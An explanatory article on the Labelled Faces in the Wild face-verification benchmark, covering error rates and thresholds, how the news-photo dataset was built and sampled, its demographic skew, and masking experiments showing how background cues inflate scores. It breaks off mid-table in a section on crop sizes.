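# The Labelled Faces in the Wild benchmark and why its verification scores say little about real-world performance

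## Face verification, its two kinds of error, and the LFW score

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two images of faces show the same person. Phones use it to compare a face with the one their owner registered, and passport gates use it to compare a traveller with the passport photograph. Since 2007 researchers have tracked progress with a public set of news photographs, Labelled Faces in the Wild (LFW; the official spelling is "Labeled"). Good systems now judge about 99.8% of its test pairs correctly, and researchers and companies still quote the figure.

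### From photograph to decision

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides the work of a modern system into two phases. During enrolment, the system stores a compact description of a person's face, called a template, made from a reference image. During recognition, it describes a new image in the same way and compares the two descriptions.

Both phases begin with a detector, a program that finds the face in the photograph. The system then usually aligns the picture by shifting and scaling it, and often rotating it, so that the eyes and mouth land in roughly standard positions. Next, it cuts out the region around the face (the crop) and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system whose embeddings have 128 numbers.

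No single number in the list stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. The network learns its own code, and in FaceNet it learns from groups of three images: an anchor $a$, a second image $p$ of the same person, and an image $n$ of somebody else. Training adjusts the network $f$ until, as far as possible,

$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2.$$

Two embeddings of the same person should be at least 0.2 closer together than embeddings of two different people. A network trained this way can compare people who were not in its training data, because it has learned to measure how similar two faces are rather than to match each face to a fixed list of names.

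Most current systems compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity. They scale each embedding to length 1, multiply the two number by number and add up the products. The result $s$ runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the embeddings are more alike. FaceNet instead uses the squared distance $d^2$ between the embeddings, which is equivalent for embeddings of length 1 because $d^2 = 2 - 2s$. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

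How a picture is prepared before it reaches the network affects the LFW score. When Schroff and colleagues gave their network a fixed crop from the centre of each picture, it scored 98.87%. When they first used a separate face detector to line the faces up, the same network scored 99.63%, reducing the wrong answers from about 68 to about 22 in 6,000. An LFW score therefore measures the whole pipeline, and the same network may score differently with another detector.

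### Two ways to be wrong

A genuine pair is two images of the same person, and an impostor pair is two images of different people, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly rejects. Some papers, including FaceNet, call the FMR the "false accept rate", and many report the true match rate, which is one minus the FNMR.

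Both rates depend on the threshold. A higher threshold requires more similarity, so fewer impostor pairs pass and more genuine pairs fail. In any large test, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some impostor pairs score higher than some genuine pairs. For example, two photographs of the same person, taken in profile and ten years apart, can look less alike than photographs of two different people.

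Suppose a hypothetical system judges 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs, the same mix as in LFW's test, and makes 6 errors of each kind. It gets 5,988 of 6,000 pairs right. The table shows what might happen when its operator moves the threshold a little in either direction.

| Threshold | False matches | False non-matches | Accuracy | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 12 | 2 | 99.77% | 0.40% | 0.07% |
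| Original | 6 | 6 | 99.80% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Higher | 1 | 13 | 99.77% | 0.03% | 0.43% |

Between the lowest threshold and the highest the false match rate falls twelvefold, and the accuracy is the same. The arithmetic behind this is short. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{FMR} + \text{FNMR}}{2},$$

so accuracy records only the sum of the two rates. A bank that fears fraud and a phone maker that fears annoyed customers would choose different rows of the table, and the accuracy column gives them no help.

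For this reason, engineers who deploy a system usually start with the error they can least tolerate. They fix a false match rate (FMR), find the threshold that produces it, and then count the genuine pairs that fail at that threshold. The threshold a system runs at is its operating point, and people normally state it as the FMR it allows. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) lists some common choices. Results on public benchmarks harder than LFW most often use an FMR of one in 10,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial systems, reports its visa and border comparisons at one in a million. Searches through very large collections may need one in 100 million or lower. At its original threshold, the invented system above accepts one impostor pair in 500, which is 2,000 times the NIST rate.

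Lowering the FMR raises the FNMR, and Dai and colleagues measured by how much on their own model. As they tightened the FMR from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 and then to one in a million, the FNMR rose from 0.46% to 0.71% and then to 1.38%. These figures make the model look better than it is, because most of the people in that test also appear in its training data. The FNMR rose much faster for people the model had not been trained on.

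Under the LFW procedure, researchers set the threshold on nine tenths of the test data and apply it to the remaining tenth. In practice they pick the value that gets the most pairs right, rather than one that meets a target FMR. For FaceNet this was a distance of 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds and 1.256 in the other. The system wrongly rejected 13 genuine pairs, though five of these turned out to be mistakes in LFW's own labels. Its score implies about 22 errors in all, so about nine were false matches. That is an FMR of roughly 0.3%, which nobody chose with an application in mind.

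### One-to-one and one-to-many

Verification compares one face with another, while identification searches for a face among many stored ones, as the police do when they check an image from a street camera against a watchlist. The stored faces form the gallery and the new image is the probe. If the person in the probe is certain to be in the gallery, the search is "closed-set" and the system only has to rank the candidates. In an "open-set" search the person may not be in the gallery, so the system must also be able to report no match.

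An FMR that looks negligible for a single pair can make an open-set search useless, because the search compares each probe with every face in the gallery, and each comparison could produce a false match. At an FMR of 0.2%, searching a gallery of 1,000 faces for someone who isn't in it produces two false matches on average. With a million faces and an FMR of one in a million, the average is still one, and if the comparisons were independent, about 63% of such searches would return at least one wrong person. An FMR of one in 100 million would reduce that to about 1%.

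LFW's makers warn on the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page that it is very difficult to extrapolate from verification to one-to-many recognition. The terms have changed since the earliest LFW papers, which use "pair matching" for what is now called verification and "face verification" for picking a person out of a known set.

### The LFW score since 2007

In 2007 a group centred on the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, released the photographs with a technical report. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues explain in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that earlier collections mostly came from studios and laboratories that controlled pose and lighting, and that they wanted pictures nobody had taken with face recognition in mind. They used 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once. The test consists of 6,000 pairs, half genuine and half impostor, so guessing gives 50%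 accuracy. The pairs are split into ten subsets. A researcher runs ten rounds, each time setting the system's parameters on nine subsets and testing on the tenth, and reports the mean of the ten accuracies.

The first scores were not far above that. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) tested Eigenfaces, a 1991 method that describes a face as a weighted mix of standard face patterns. It got 60.02% of the pairs right. The best recogniser they could find, by Eric Nowak and Frédéric Jurie, got 72.45%, and slightly more on aligned images. Scores rose quickly after that.

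| Year | System | LFW accuracy | Wrong pairs in 6,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Eigenfaces | 60.02% | 2,399 |
| 2008 | Nowak and Jurie, aligned images | 73.93% | 1,564 |
| 2009 | Kumar's attribute and simile classifiers | 85.29% | 883 |
| 2011 | Associate-predict model | 90.57% | 566 |
| 2014 | DeepFace (Facebook) | 97.35% | 159 |
| 2015 | FaceNet (Google) | 99.63% | 22 |
| 2026 | Public ArcFace model | 99.82% | 11 |

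Most of these figures come from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey by LFW's curators, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues. The survey gives 73.93% for Nowak and Jurie on aligned images, but the 2008 paper printed 73.33%. The curators say the 2009 score should be 84.52%. Neeraj Kumar's system had failed to process 53 of the pairs, and its developers counted about 85% of those as correct, although the rules count a missing answer as wrong.

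The systems in the table also differ in their training data. Nowak and Jurie's method trained only on LFW's own pairs. Kumar's system used outside pictures to learn 65 describable traits, such as age and hair colour, and to judge whether parts of a face resembled those of certain reference people. DeepFace, among the first systems to reach a very high score with a deep neural network, trained on 4 million images of about 4,000 people. FaceNet trained on between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. LFW's curators responded by sorting results into six categories according to the data a system may use, and every system in the table from 2009 to 2015 falls in the most permissive. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that when a company trains on a huge private collection, outsiders cannot tell how much of the score comes from a better method and how much from the data.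 The scores in the table rose as the conditions loosened, so the rise cannot be credited to better algorithms alone.

The last row comes from Dai and colleagues, who reproduced the published score of a freely available model before using it for other work. The model was trained on 17 million images of 360,000 people with ArcFace, a method that spreads the embeddings of different people apart by angle. Its score differs from FaceNet's by about eleven pairs out of 6,000.

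Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2016), in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, asked whether near-perfect results on LFW meant that face recognition was solved, and proposed a test that hides the right face among up to a million others. The FaceNet paper had already given reason for caution. Schroff and colleagues also tested the network design behind their LFW record on about a million of Google's photographs, showing people who were not in the training data. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000 impostor pairs, it accepted 87.9% of the genuine pairs and rejected about one in eight, compared with 13 in 3,000 on LFW. The stricter threshold and the different photographs must each explain part of the gap, and wrong labels in Google's collection may explain some of it, but the two results do not show how much each contributes.

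A system that scores 99.8% on LFW may therefore perform very differently at a border gate, on a phone or behind a street camera.

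## How the dataset was built from news photographs

LFW's photographs passed through several filters before they reached the test, and most of those filters removed hard cases of the kind a border gate has to handle. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe the steps in their 2007 technical report. They gathered captioned news pictures, ran a face detector on them, removed duplicates, named the people, cropped and resized the faces, and drew the pairs. They did not publish how many faces each step removed, so readers have to infer a filter's effect from its rule and from the pictures that remain.

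### Half a million captioned pictures

The raw pictures came from an earlier project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Names and Faces in the News* (Berg et al., 2004) describes collecting about half a million pictures and captions from Yahoo News over roughly two years. The paper's sample captions date from 2002 and 2003, credit photographers at Reuters and Agence France-Presse, and name people such as Donald Rumsfeld, Kate Winslet and the tennis player Lleyton Hewitt. The short collecting period limits how much anyone in the set can age. Unless an agency reissued an old picture, two LFW photographs of the same person should have been taken no more than about two years apart, whereas a passport photograph may be nearly ten years old when its owner uses it at a border gate.

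Berg's group wanted a program to name the faces without human help. The program found 44,773 reasonably large faces, and from each caption it took any run of two or more capitalised words followed by a present-tense verb, so "Donald Rumsfeld looks on" yielded the name "Donald Rumsfeld". Many pictures had several faces and several names, so the program had to match them. It first gave each face a random name from its caption. Then it averaged the numerical descriptions of all the faces that shared a name, reassigned each face to the name in its caption with the closest average, and repeated these two steps until the assignments stopped changing.

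This worked well enough to be useful, but 26% of the 19,355 faces had the wrong name. The group cut the error rate to 5.2% by discarding doubtful cases, which left only 4,545 faces. Some labels, such as "United Nations" and "Justice Department", were not people's names. *Who's In the Picture* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2004) improved the results by also using the wording of the caption to work out who was in the photograph. Learned-Miller and colleagues put the accuracy of the resulting labels at 77%.

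Several research groups had started testing recognition systems on these pictures, each with its own cleaned-up selection. The Massachusetts team, which included Tamara Berg, decided to make one cleaned-up set for everyone. They went back to the raw pictures and named the faces by hand.

### Which faces stayed in

The team first ran the Viola-Jones detector on every picture. This program slides a window across an image at many sizes and looks for patterns of light and dark typical of a face. They used a version built for frontal faces, and an operator deleted the false detections. The detector tends to miss people who have turned away from the camera, so few of them entered the set. In their later survey, Learned-Miller and colleagues say that most LFW faces are within 20 degrees of frontal, which makes pose easier to handle than in some newer collections. The Berkeley collection also favored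 frontal faces because, as Berg, Berg and colleagues explain in *Names and Faces*, their detector, a different program, could not find three-quarter or side views.

Filtering with a detector had a practical purpose. Researchers could work on recognition without having to build a detector, and a recogniser that did well on LFW should also do well in a complete system that used Viola-Jones as its first stage. In 2008 Learned-Miller and colleagues went further, writing that LFW performance carries over "by construction" to such a system. That is true only of the faces the detector finds. At a gate or in a street, a system that overlooks a face has failed to recognise the person, but LFW scores don't count these failures because the dataset leaves out faces that Viola-Jones missed.

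The operator then named each face from the caption or from general knowledge, and dropped the face if neither identified it. This excluded bystanders and people in crowds, who make up most of the faces a street camera records, and left people whom the press names. The operator also combined pictures of the same person captioned with different names, such as "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara". A wrong caption could lead to a wrong label, and a few such errors remain in the test pairs.

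Removing duplicates made the test harder. The raw collection contained many copies of the same news picture, some differing only in cropping, size or compression. Learned-Miller and colleagues treated two files as duplicates if they judged that both came from one original photograph, and they worked hard to delete the extra copies. They worried that the copies would cause some algorithms to overfit, that is, to learn peculiarities of the training pictures that don't help with new ones.

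The dataset's creators kept any photograph that was clearly distinct, even if it closely resembled another. They give the example of celebrities whom different photographers seem to have caught at almost the same moment from slightly different angles. When two such pictures are drawn as a same-person pair, the person has the same clothes, hairstyle and expression in both, with the same lighting and usually the same background. The creators did not report how many of these near-duplicates remain. They may not be typical, since pictures of one person often come from quite different settings, according to the creators, such as an athlete during a match and at a news conference.

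### The 250-pixel square

The Viola-Jones detector marks each face with a square that usually leaves out part of the head. To include the rest, the team enlarged the square 2.2 times in both width and height, cut out the larger region and resized it to 250 by 250 pixels. If the enlarged square ran past the edge of the photograph, they filled the gap with black.

In the finished picture the detector's original square is therefore 250 / 2.2 ≈ 114 pixels wide, and its share of the area is

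$$\left(\frac{1}{2.2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4.84} \approx 21\%.$$

Nearly four fifths of the picture, about 49,600 of its 62,500 pixels, lies outside the square. This area includes hair, ears, chin and neck, as well as clothing, background and sometimes other people's faces, which the makers tell users to ignore. Berg and colleagues, using the same source material, had cropped each face to the eyes, nose and mouth so that the background could not affect recognition. LFW lets users choose whether to crop the picture to the face or use all of it. Researchers have used masking experiments to find out how many answers a system can get right from the surroundings.

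Resizing also hides how much detail the original photograph held. Suppose the detector's square is 40 pixels wide in one news picture and 400 in another. The enlarged regions are 88 and 880 pixels wide, so resizing stretches the first to nearly three times its width and shrinks the second to less than a third. Both become 250-pixel pictures with a face about 114 pixels across, but the first still has only 40 pixels' worth of information about the face, and the second has lost detail that a good system could have used. Because the finished pictures are all the same size, a researcher cannot use them to sort the test pairs by original resolution and see how accuracy falls as faces get smaller, which is one of the main things to know when choosing a system for a distant camera.

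Because the crop is based on the detector's output, faces are usually but not always centred and at a similar scale. The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page now also offers three versions of the pictures with the faces aligned by software. According to the page, two of these, "LFW-a" and the "deep funneled" images, give better results than the originals with most algorithms. Two LFW scores may therefore come from different versions of the same photographs.

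### The people in the pictures

Most people in LFW appear only once. The counts below come from the 2008 paper by Learned-Miller and colleagues, except that the number of images in the first row is corrected to 4,069. The paper prints 4,096, a misprint that doesn't match the total.

| Images of the person | People | Images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,069 | 4,069 | 30.7% |
| 2–5 | 1,369 | 3,739 | 28.3% |
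| 6–10 | 168 | 1,251 | 9.5% |
| 11–20 | 86 | 1,251 | 9.5% |
| 21–30 | 25 | 613 | 4.6% |
| 31–80 | 27 | 1,170 | 8.8% |
| More than 80 | 5 | 1,140 | 8.6% |

Only the 1,680 people with two or more images can appear in a genuine pair. George W. Bush, the US president when the pictures came out, has 530 images, which is 4% of the dataset and nearly half of the images in the bottom row.

About a quarter of the people in LFW are women. *AFIF4* (Afifi and Abdelhamed, 2017) counted 4,272 males and 1,477 females, or 25.7% female. Its labels started as automatic guesses, which Afifi and Abdelhamed followed by looking up first names in a database and checking the pictures by eye three times to remove mistakes. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower figure of 22.5%, taken from a 2014 study by Hu Han and Anil Jain in which three crowd workers judged the sex, race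 and age of the person in each image. The two figures are consistent if the lower one is a share of images rather than of people. LFW would then have about 2.0 images for each woman and 2.4 for each man.

Gebru and colleagues report from the same study that 83.5% are White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian, and that 1.57% are 20 or younger, about 32% are between 21 and 40, about 46% between 41 and 60, and 21.2% over 60. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes in its entry on LFW that these labels record how the faces looked to strangers. Three racial categories are also too few to describe people from all over the world. The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page gives no percentages, but it says the set has very few children, no babies and very few people over 80, and that many ethnicities have "very minor representation or none at all".

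### How the pairs were drawn

To make a genuine pair, Learned-Miller and colleagues picked a person at random from those with at least two images, then picked two of that person's images at random. If they had already drawn that pair, they drew again. Each eligible person had the same chance of being picked at each draw, which kept George W. Bush from dominating the test even though his 530 images could form 140,185 different pairs.

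People still did not appear equally often. Each of the test's ten subsets has 300 genuine pairs but, on average, only 168 people with two or more images, so each of these people must supply about 1.8 pairs on average. Someone with only two images can supply just one pair, so the extra pairs came from people with more photographs, who tend to be more famous.

For an impostor pair, they picked two different people at random and one image of each, without trying to match them in any way. The make-up of the set then determines how different the two people are likely to look. Using Afifi and Abdelhamed's counts, the chance that a pair consists of one man and one woman is

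$$\frac{2 \times 4{,}272 \times 1{,}477}{5{,}749 \times 5{,}748} \approx 38\%.$$

About 1,150 of the 3,000 impostor pairs should therefore be a man and a woman. By the same reasoning, using Han and Jain's percentages, 29% of the pairs should differ in racial category and 65% in age band. If sex, race and age were independent, only about 16% of the impostor pairs, fewer than 500, would match on all three. This is a rough estimate, because the three are not fully independent and Han and Jain's percentages probably describe images rather than people. Still, a system could reject a large share of LFW's impostor pairs without comparing fine details of the faces.

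Learned-Miller and colleagues similarly note in their survey that many verification pairs are easy, because two random people often look very different and two random pictures of one person are often much alike. Random impostors are a reasonable model of a stranger who picks up a lost phone, but a poor one of the owner's sister, or of a thief who chose a stolen passport because the photograph looks like him.

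Random drawing also leaves very few pairs in which both people belong to a group that is rare in the dataset. On the percentages above, about 21 of the 3,000 impostor pairs would show two Black people and about 19 would show two Asian people. If a system wrongly matched one in ten pairs of Asian strangers, it would get about two of the 6,000 pairs wrong, which would lower its accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. The same error rate would make the system useless at a border crossing where most travellers are Asian.

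### Two views and six protocols

The team divided the data in two ways, which they call views. View 1, for development, has 2,200 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, half of them genuine (two photographs of the same person). Researchers can use it as often as they like while trying out designs. View 2 is the 6,000-pair test that produces published scores. The team assigned each person at random to one of ten subsets and drew all pairs within a subset, so each round tests the system on people who were not in the nine subsets used to tune it.

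Learned-Miller and colleagues wanted each researcher to run View 2 once, on a finished system. If someone tries 20 versions of a system on the same test and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high, because some versions do well by luck. They also required a system to judge each test pair without using information from the other test pairs.

The team knew they could not enforce the rules against tuning to the test pairs. They acknowledged that keeping the pairs secret was the best protection, but published everything for practical reasons. They hoped that clear instructions would help and that the dataset's size and difficulty would limit the damage. The difficulty offers much less protection now that leading systems get almost every pair right. The two views also share photographs, because the team drew both from the whole collection. They accepted this overlap to keep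 each view large, and expected the resulting bias to be very small in most cases.

The original rules set out two training protocols. Under the "image-restricted" protocol, researchers must ignore the names and know only whether each given pair matches. Under the "unrestricted" protocol, they may also use the names to form more pairs. For example, if the training data pair Bush's 10th picture with his 12th and his 42nd with his 50th, a researcher may use his name to form four more genuine pairs, such as the 10th with the 42nd.

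The curators now sort results into six categories from a 2014 update by Learned-Miller and colleagues, who call them protocols. The table shows what each one permits.

| Protocol | Match labels on LFW training pairs | Names on LFW training images | Outside face images | Outside identity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No | No | Yes | No |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | Yes | No | No | No |
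| Unrestricted, no outside data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted, labelled outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Label-free" data may show faces but must not reveal which of them belong to the same person. This rules out video, because following a face from one frame to the next yields genuine pairs even without names. A ready-made alignment program also counts as outside data if its developers trained it on other faces. An unsupervised system has no accuracy score because it has no legitimate way to choose a threshold. The curators therefore rank such systems by the area under the curve of true match rate against false match rate as the threshold varies.

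Under all six protocols, no system may train on any image of a person who appears in the LFW test set, even if the image comes from elsewhere. The curators ask authors to declare that their training data comply. In 2007, when most systems learned from LFW's own training pairs, the division into subsets ensured this automatically. A developer who trains on web photographs of hundreds of thousands of people has to search them for the people in LFW, many of whom are among the most photographed in the world.

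### The biases the makers admitted in 2007

Learned-Miller and colleagues wrote in the original report that the set "clearly has its own biases" and named two. Few of the pictures have extreme or very low lighting, and the detector had left few faces seen from the side, above or below. They added that no single collection could represent the faces found in every application.

LFW's creators considered the variety in its photographs very large, and it was, compared with the other collections available in 2007. BioID, one of the collections they discuss, has 1,521 greyscale pictures of 23 people, taken in a small number of homes and offices. The outdoor pictures in the much bigger Face Recognition Grand Challenge show each person twice, once smiling and once with a neutral expression. LFW has pictures of thousands of people in whatever pose, clothing and surroundings the photographer found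 them.

The 2007 report describes LFW as having a broad distribution of races and ethnicities, in contrast to the mostly white BioID, but gives no counts by sex, race or age. Han and Jain published their percentages seven years later. The dataset's makers have since listed the missing groups on the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page. They also say there that poor lighting, extreme pose, strong occlusion (something covering part of the face) and low resolution "do not constitute a major part of LFW", and they warn against using the set to vet commercial software.

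## Masking experiments: how much the background gives away

Press photographers mostly photograph public figures at work, such as a president at a lectern in front of a flag, a tennis player on court in a sponsor's kit, or an actress on a red carpet. Two photographs of the same person in LFW therefore often come from the same event or the same kind of event, with matching clothes, lighting and background colours. Photographs of two different people, drawn at random from thousands, match in these ways much less often. A viewer or a program can therefore guess which pairs show the same person without comparing the faces.

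Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of genuine pairs share a recognisable setting and only 2% of impostor pairs do. A program that declares a match whenever the settings agree gets 30% of the genuine pairs and 98% of the impostor pairs right, or 64% overall. At a border gate, the same program would reject every traveller, because the passport photograph is taken in a studio or booth and the new picture at the gate, so the settings never agree.

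LFW enlarges the face detector's square 2.2 times in each dimension, so nearly four fifths of each picture lies outside that square and is available to a program that uses the background. To test how much this area helps, researchers have covered parts of the picture and changed how much of it a system receives.

### People who could not see the face

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), Kumar, Berg and colleagues ran three tests with human raters on all 6,000 LFW test pairs. They recruited the raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten raters judged each pair and stated their confidence, and the researchers averaged the ten replies.

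In one test, the raters saw the original pictures. In another, a mask blacked out most of each picture but left the eyes, nose and mouth visible, and sometimes parts of the hair, ears and neck. In the third, the researchers inverted the mask to cover the face and leave everything else visible.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy | Wrong pairs in 6,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.20% | 48 |
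| Face only | 97.53% | 148 |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% | 344 |

The paper reports a total of 240,000 decisions, but it describes only three tests of 60,000 decisions each, which make 180,000. The accuracies are also based on the averaged answers of ten raters. Averaging cancels out some careless answers, so a single rater would probably have done worse.

Raters who could not see the face still beat every program of the time, including Kumar's own, which scored 85.29%.

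Raters could judge most pairs from the surroundings alone, but they seldom needed them. When a mask hid the surroundings, raters made only about 100 more mistakes, because the face usually led them to the same answer. The five-point gap between 94.27% with the face hidden and 99.20% with the full image therefore understates how much the face contributed.

The inverted mask also left much of the person in view. Hair, neck, build and clothing usually reveal someone's sex and give some idea of age and race, and LFW's randomly drawn impostor pairs make this information very useful. About 38% of those pairs should consist of a man and a woman. A rater who could tell only the sex, and who called every same-sex pair a match, would get all the genuine pairs and 38% of the impostor pairs right, for an accuracy of 69%. On the rough estimate that 16% of impostor pairs agree in sex, racial category and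 age band, a rater who could read all three without error would score

$$\frac{100\% + 84\%}{2} = 92\%.$$

People can't judge an age band that reliably from a haircut and a necktie, so background details such as lecterns and curtains probably helped a good deal too. But the calculation means that 94.27% does not measure how many pairs come from the same event. Some raters will also have recognised celebrities by their hair or build.

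Some of these cues would work better than others outside LFW. A person's ears and build stay the same from one event to the next, and a hairstyle often does, so an identity check could reasonably use them to some extent. A lectern would be no help once the person had left the event. The inverted mask left all of these cues visible together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the raters' success would carry over to a border gate.

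The experiment also does not establish that any program used the surroundings. Kumar and colleagues treated it as a warning and advised developers to ignore the regions outside the face, which "could artificially boost accuracy in a manner not applicable on real data". They masked those regions for their own system.

Masking the background does not remove every trace of the event, because the same light also falls on the face. Several of the 65 traits that Kumar's system measured describe the photograph more than the person: flash, harsh or soft lighting, blur, whether the picture is posed, and whether it is in colour. Two pictures from one news conference are likely to agree on most of these even after a tight crop. The system also used two quality measures based on image and file size, part of a small group of extra features that raised accuracy slightly. A compressed file is larger when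 the background is busy, so if the researchers measured the original files, the file size still carried a little information about the background.

### A program that could not see the head

Testing whether a shared event is what makes the surroundings useful requires pictures sorted by event. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) used such pictures, taken from personal albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr rather than from LFW, to study whether people can protect their privacy by hiding their heads.

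Their task was identification rather than verification. The program received about ten labelled pictures of each person and had to name the person in a new picture. It combined 17 neural-network descriptions of the head, the body and the whole scene. In some runs the researchers blacked out every head and retrained the networks on those pictures. They also compared two ways of dividing the albums, one where the new pictures mostly came from the same events as the labelled ones and one where they came from different days.

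| New pictures | Head visible | Head blacked out | Always naming the most frequent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same events | 91.5% | 80.9% | 1.04% |
| Different days | 47.4% | 14.7% | 4.65% |

When the photos came from the same events, hiding the head lowered the program's accuracy by only about 11 percentage points, so most of that accuracy came from clothes and scenery. With heads hidden and photos from different days, the program lost more than four fifths of its correct answers, although its accuracy of 14.7% was still about three times what it would get by always naming the most frequent person.

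The last column differs between the rows because the two divisions contain different mixes of people, so the change of day may not explain the whole gap. The program is also a decade old, and a current one would do better with visible heads. The results are still strong evidence for the mechanism, because the surroundings lost most of their usefulness when the event changed. LFW's genuine pairs mix the two situations in unknown proportions.

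### Blank corners and simple filters

Doubts about face collections were already in print when LFW was new. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, Shamir (2008) cut a small patch containing no face or hair from the edge of every picture in six older collections. His program calculated 2,633 measurements of texture, brightness and edges for each patch. It gave more weight to measurements that better separated the people in the training pictures, then assigned each new patch to the person whose patches it most resembled. He trained it on 80% of each person's pictures, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. For the largest collection, FERET, he used four training pictures and one test picture per person.

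| Collection | People | Patch (pixels) | Chance | Accuracy from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B | 10 | 100 × 300 | 10% | 99% |
| Essex | 100 | 42 × 100 | 1% | 97% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 25 × 200 | 10% | 94% |
| ORL | 40 | 20 × 20 | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 42 × 80 | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 42 × 80 | 2.6% | 58% |
| Color FERET | 994 | 100 × 100 | about 0.1% | 13.5% |

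Two of these results have ordinary explanations. The makers of the Essex set deliberately gave each person a different background, and the ORL patches usually include a bit of clothing. But the JAFFE patches look blank, and everyone in Yale B seems to have sat in front of the same background. Shamir attributed such results to the way the pictures were taken. If a photographer takes all of one person's pictures in a single sitting, small differences in light or camera settings can distinguish that sitting from others, and a program can measure differences that people don't notice. He recommended taking each picture in a new collection on a different day.

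Shamir did not test LFW, so his percentages can't be assumed to hold for it. *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, a later study by Model and Shamir, used patches of 20 by 20 pixels from nine collections. Accuracy was far above chance in collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100 (70.6% against a chance level of 1%). The effect was much weaker in collections gathered from many sources, such as ImageNet (0.69% against 0.15%) and PASCAL (7.6% against 5.3%). LFW's pictures come from many photographers, so it should behave more like these collections, except in pairs of pictures from a single event.

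Shamir also proposed a correction for inflated scores,

$$P = C - \left(B - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $C$ is the accuracy on the faces, $B$ the accuracy on the background, $N$ the number of people and $P$ the supposed true accuracy. The formula subtracts whatever the background achieves beyond chance. The human tests on LFW provide a way to check the idea, with a chance level of 50% because each answer is yes or no. It gives 97.53 − (94.27 − 50) = 53.26%. On this reckoning the raters who saw only faces were barely better than guessing, although the background was black and could not have helped them. The formula fails because it assumes that nobody could have recognised a person from the face if the background also gave the answer away. A high background accuracy is a reason to suspect a score, but it can't be used to calculate how inflated the score is.

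In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008), Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo ran a deliberately crude program on respected tests. It imitated the first stage of visual processing in the brain with 96 filters, each of which responds to edges of a certain orientation and width, and had no special means of coping with changes in an object's position, size or pose. On Caltech101, a set of photographs in 102 categories whose backgrounds tend to go with the category, it got 61% right with 15 training pictures per category and 67% with 30, as good as or better than the leading systems. The team then rendered artificial cars and aeroplanes and varied their position, size and pose. As the variation increased, the program's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of chance with two categories.

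In *How Far Can You Get With a Modern Face Recognition Test Set...?* (2009), Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox scored 68% on LFW by comparing the brightness of the two pictures pixel by pixel. With simple edge filters they reached 79.35%, then a record. The filters did no better than chance on synthetic faces with realistic changes of view.

These results do not isolate the effect of the background. Most LFW faces are a similar size and look towards the camera, so a crude comparison of two pictures can also pick up hair, face shape and lighting. Pinto and his colleagues showed that a program could lead the LFW rankings in 2009 without being able to recognise a face from a new angle.

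With synthetic pictures, a researcher can change only the background and so separate its effect from other causes. *Subtasks of Unconstrained Face Recognition*, written when the best LFW scores were around 95%, describes matching tests on 400 artificial faces. Each test isolates one kind of change or a chosen combination. One of the nine models tested, HMAX-C2, handled background clutter much worse than earlier papers had suggested.

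The simplest way to keep using LFW's own photographs was to crop out the background. *LFWcrop Face Dataset* offers a version of LFW cropped for this purpose, and cites the concern that background could raise face-matching accuracy unrealistically. It cuts the same box, about 84 pixels wide, out of every picture and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. The box was chosen by looking at 40 random LFW faces. It covers about 11% of the original picture and fits inside the detector's square. Because the box never moves, faces that were off-centre or tilted in LFW remain so in LFWcrop.

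Scores on LFWcrop come from images with nearly all the scenery and clothing removed, though the lighting on the face remains. The background could have raised early scores on whole or loosely cropped pictures, but it is impossible to tell by how much from the scores alone.

### Changing the crop for current systems

Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested two kinds of current system on the same LFW pictures at three crop sizes: a tight 112 by 112 pixels, a looser 160 by 160, and the full 250 by 250. ArcFace and AdaFace are face-specific models, trained only to tell faces apart. CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA are vision-language models, trained on pictures and text of all kinds. The table gives the true match rate at an FMR of one in 10,000.

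| Model | 112 × 112 | 160 × 160 | 250 × 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.86% | 99.14% | 32.88% |
| AdaFace, trained on WebFace4M | 98.99% | 99.24% | 56.22% |
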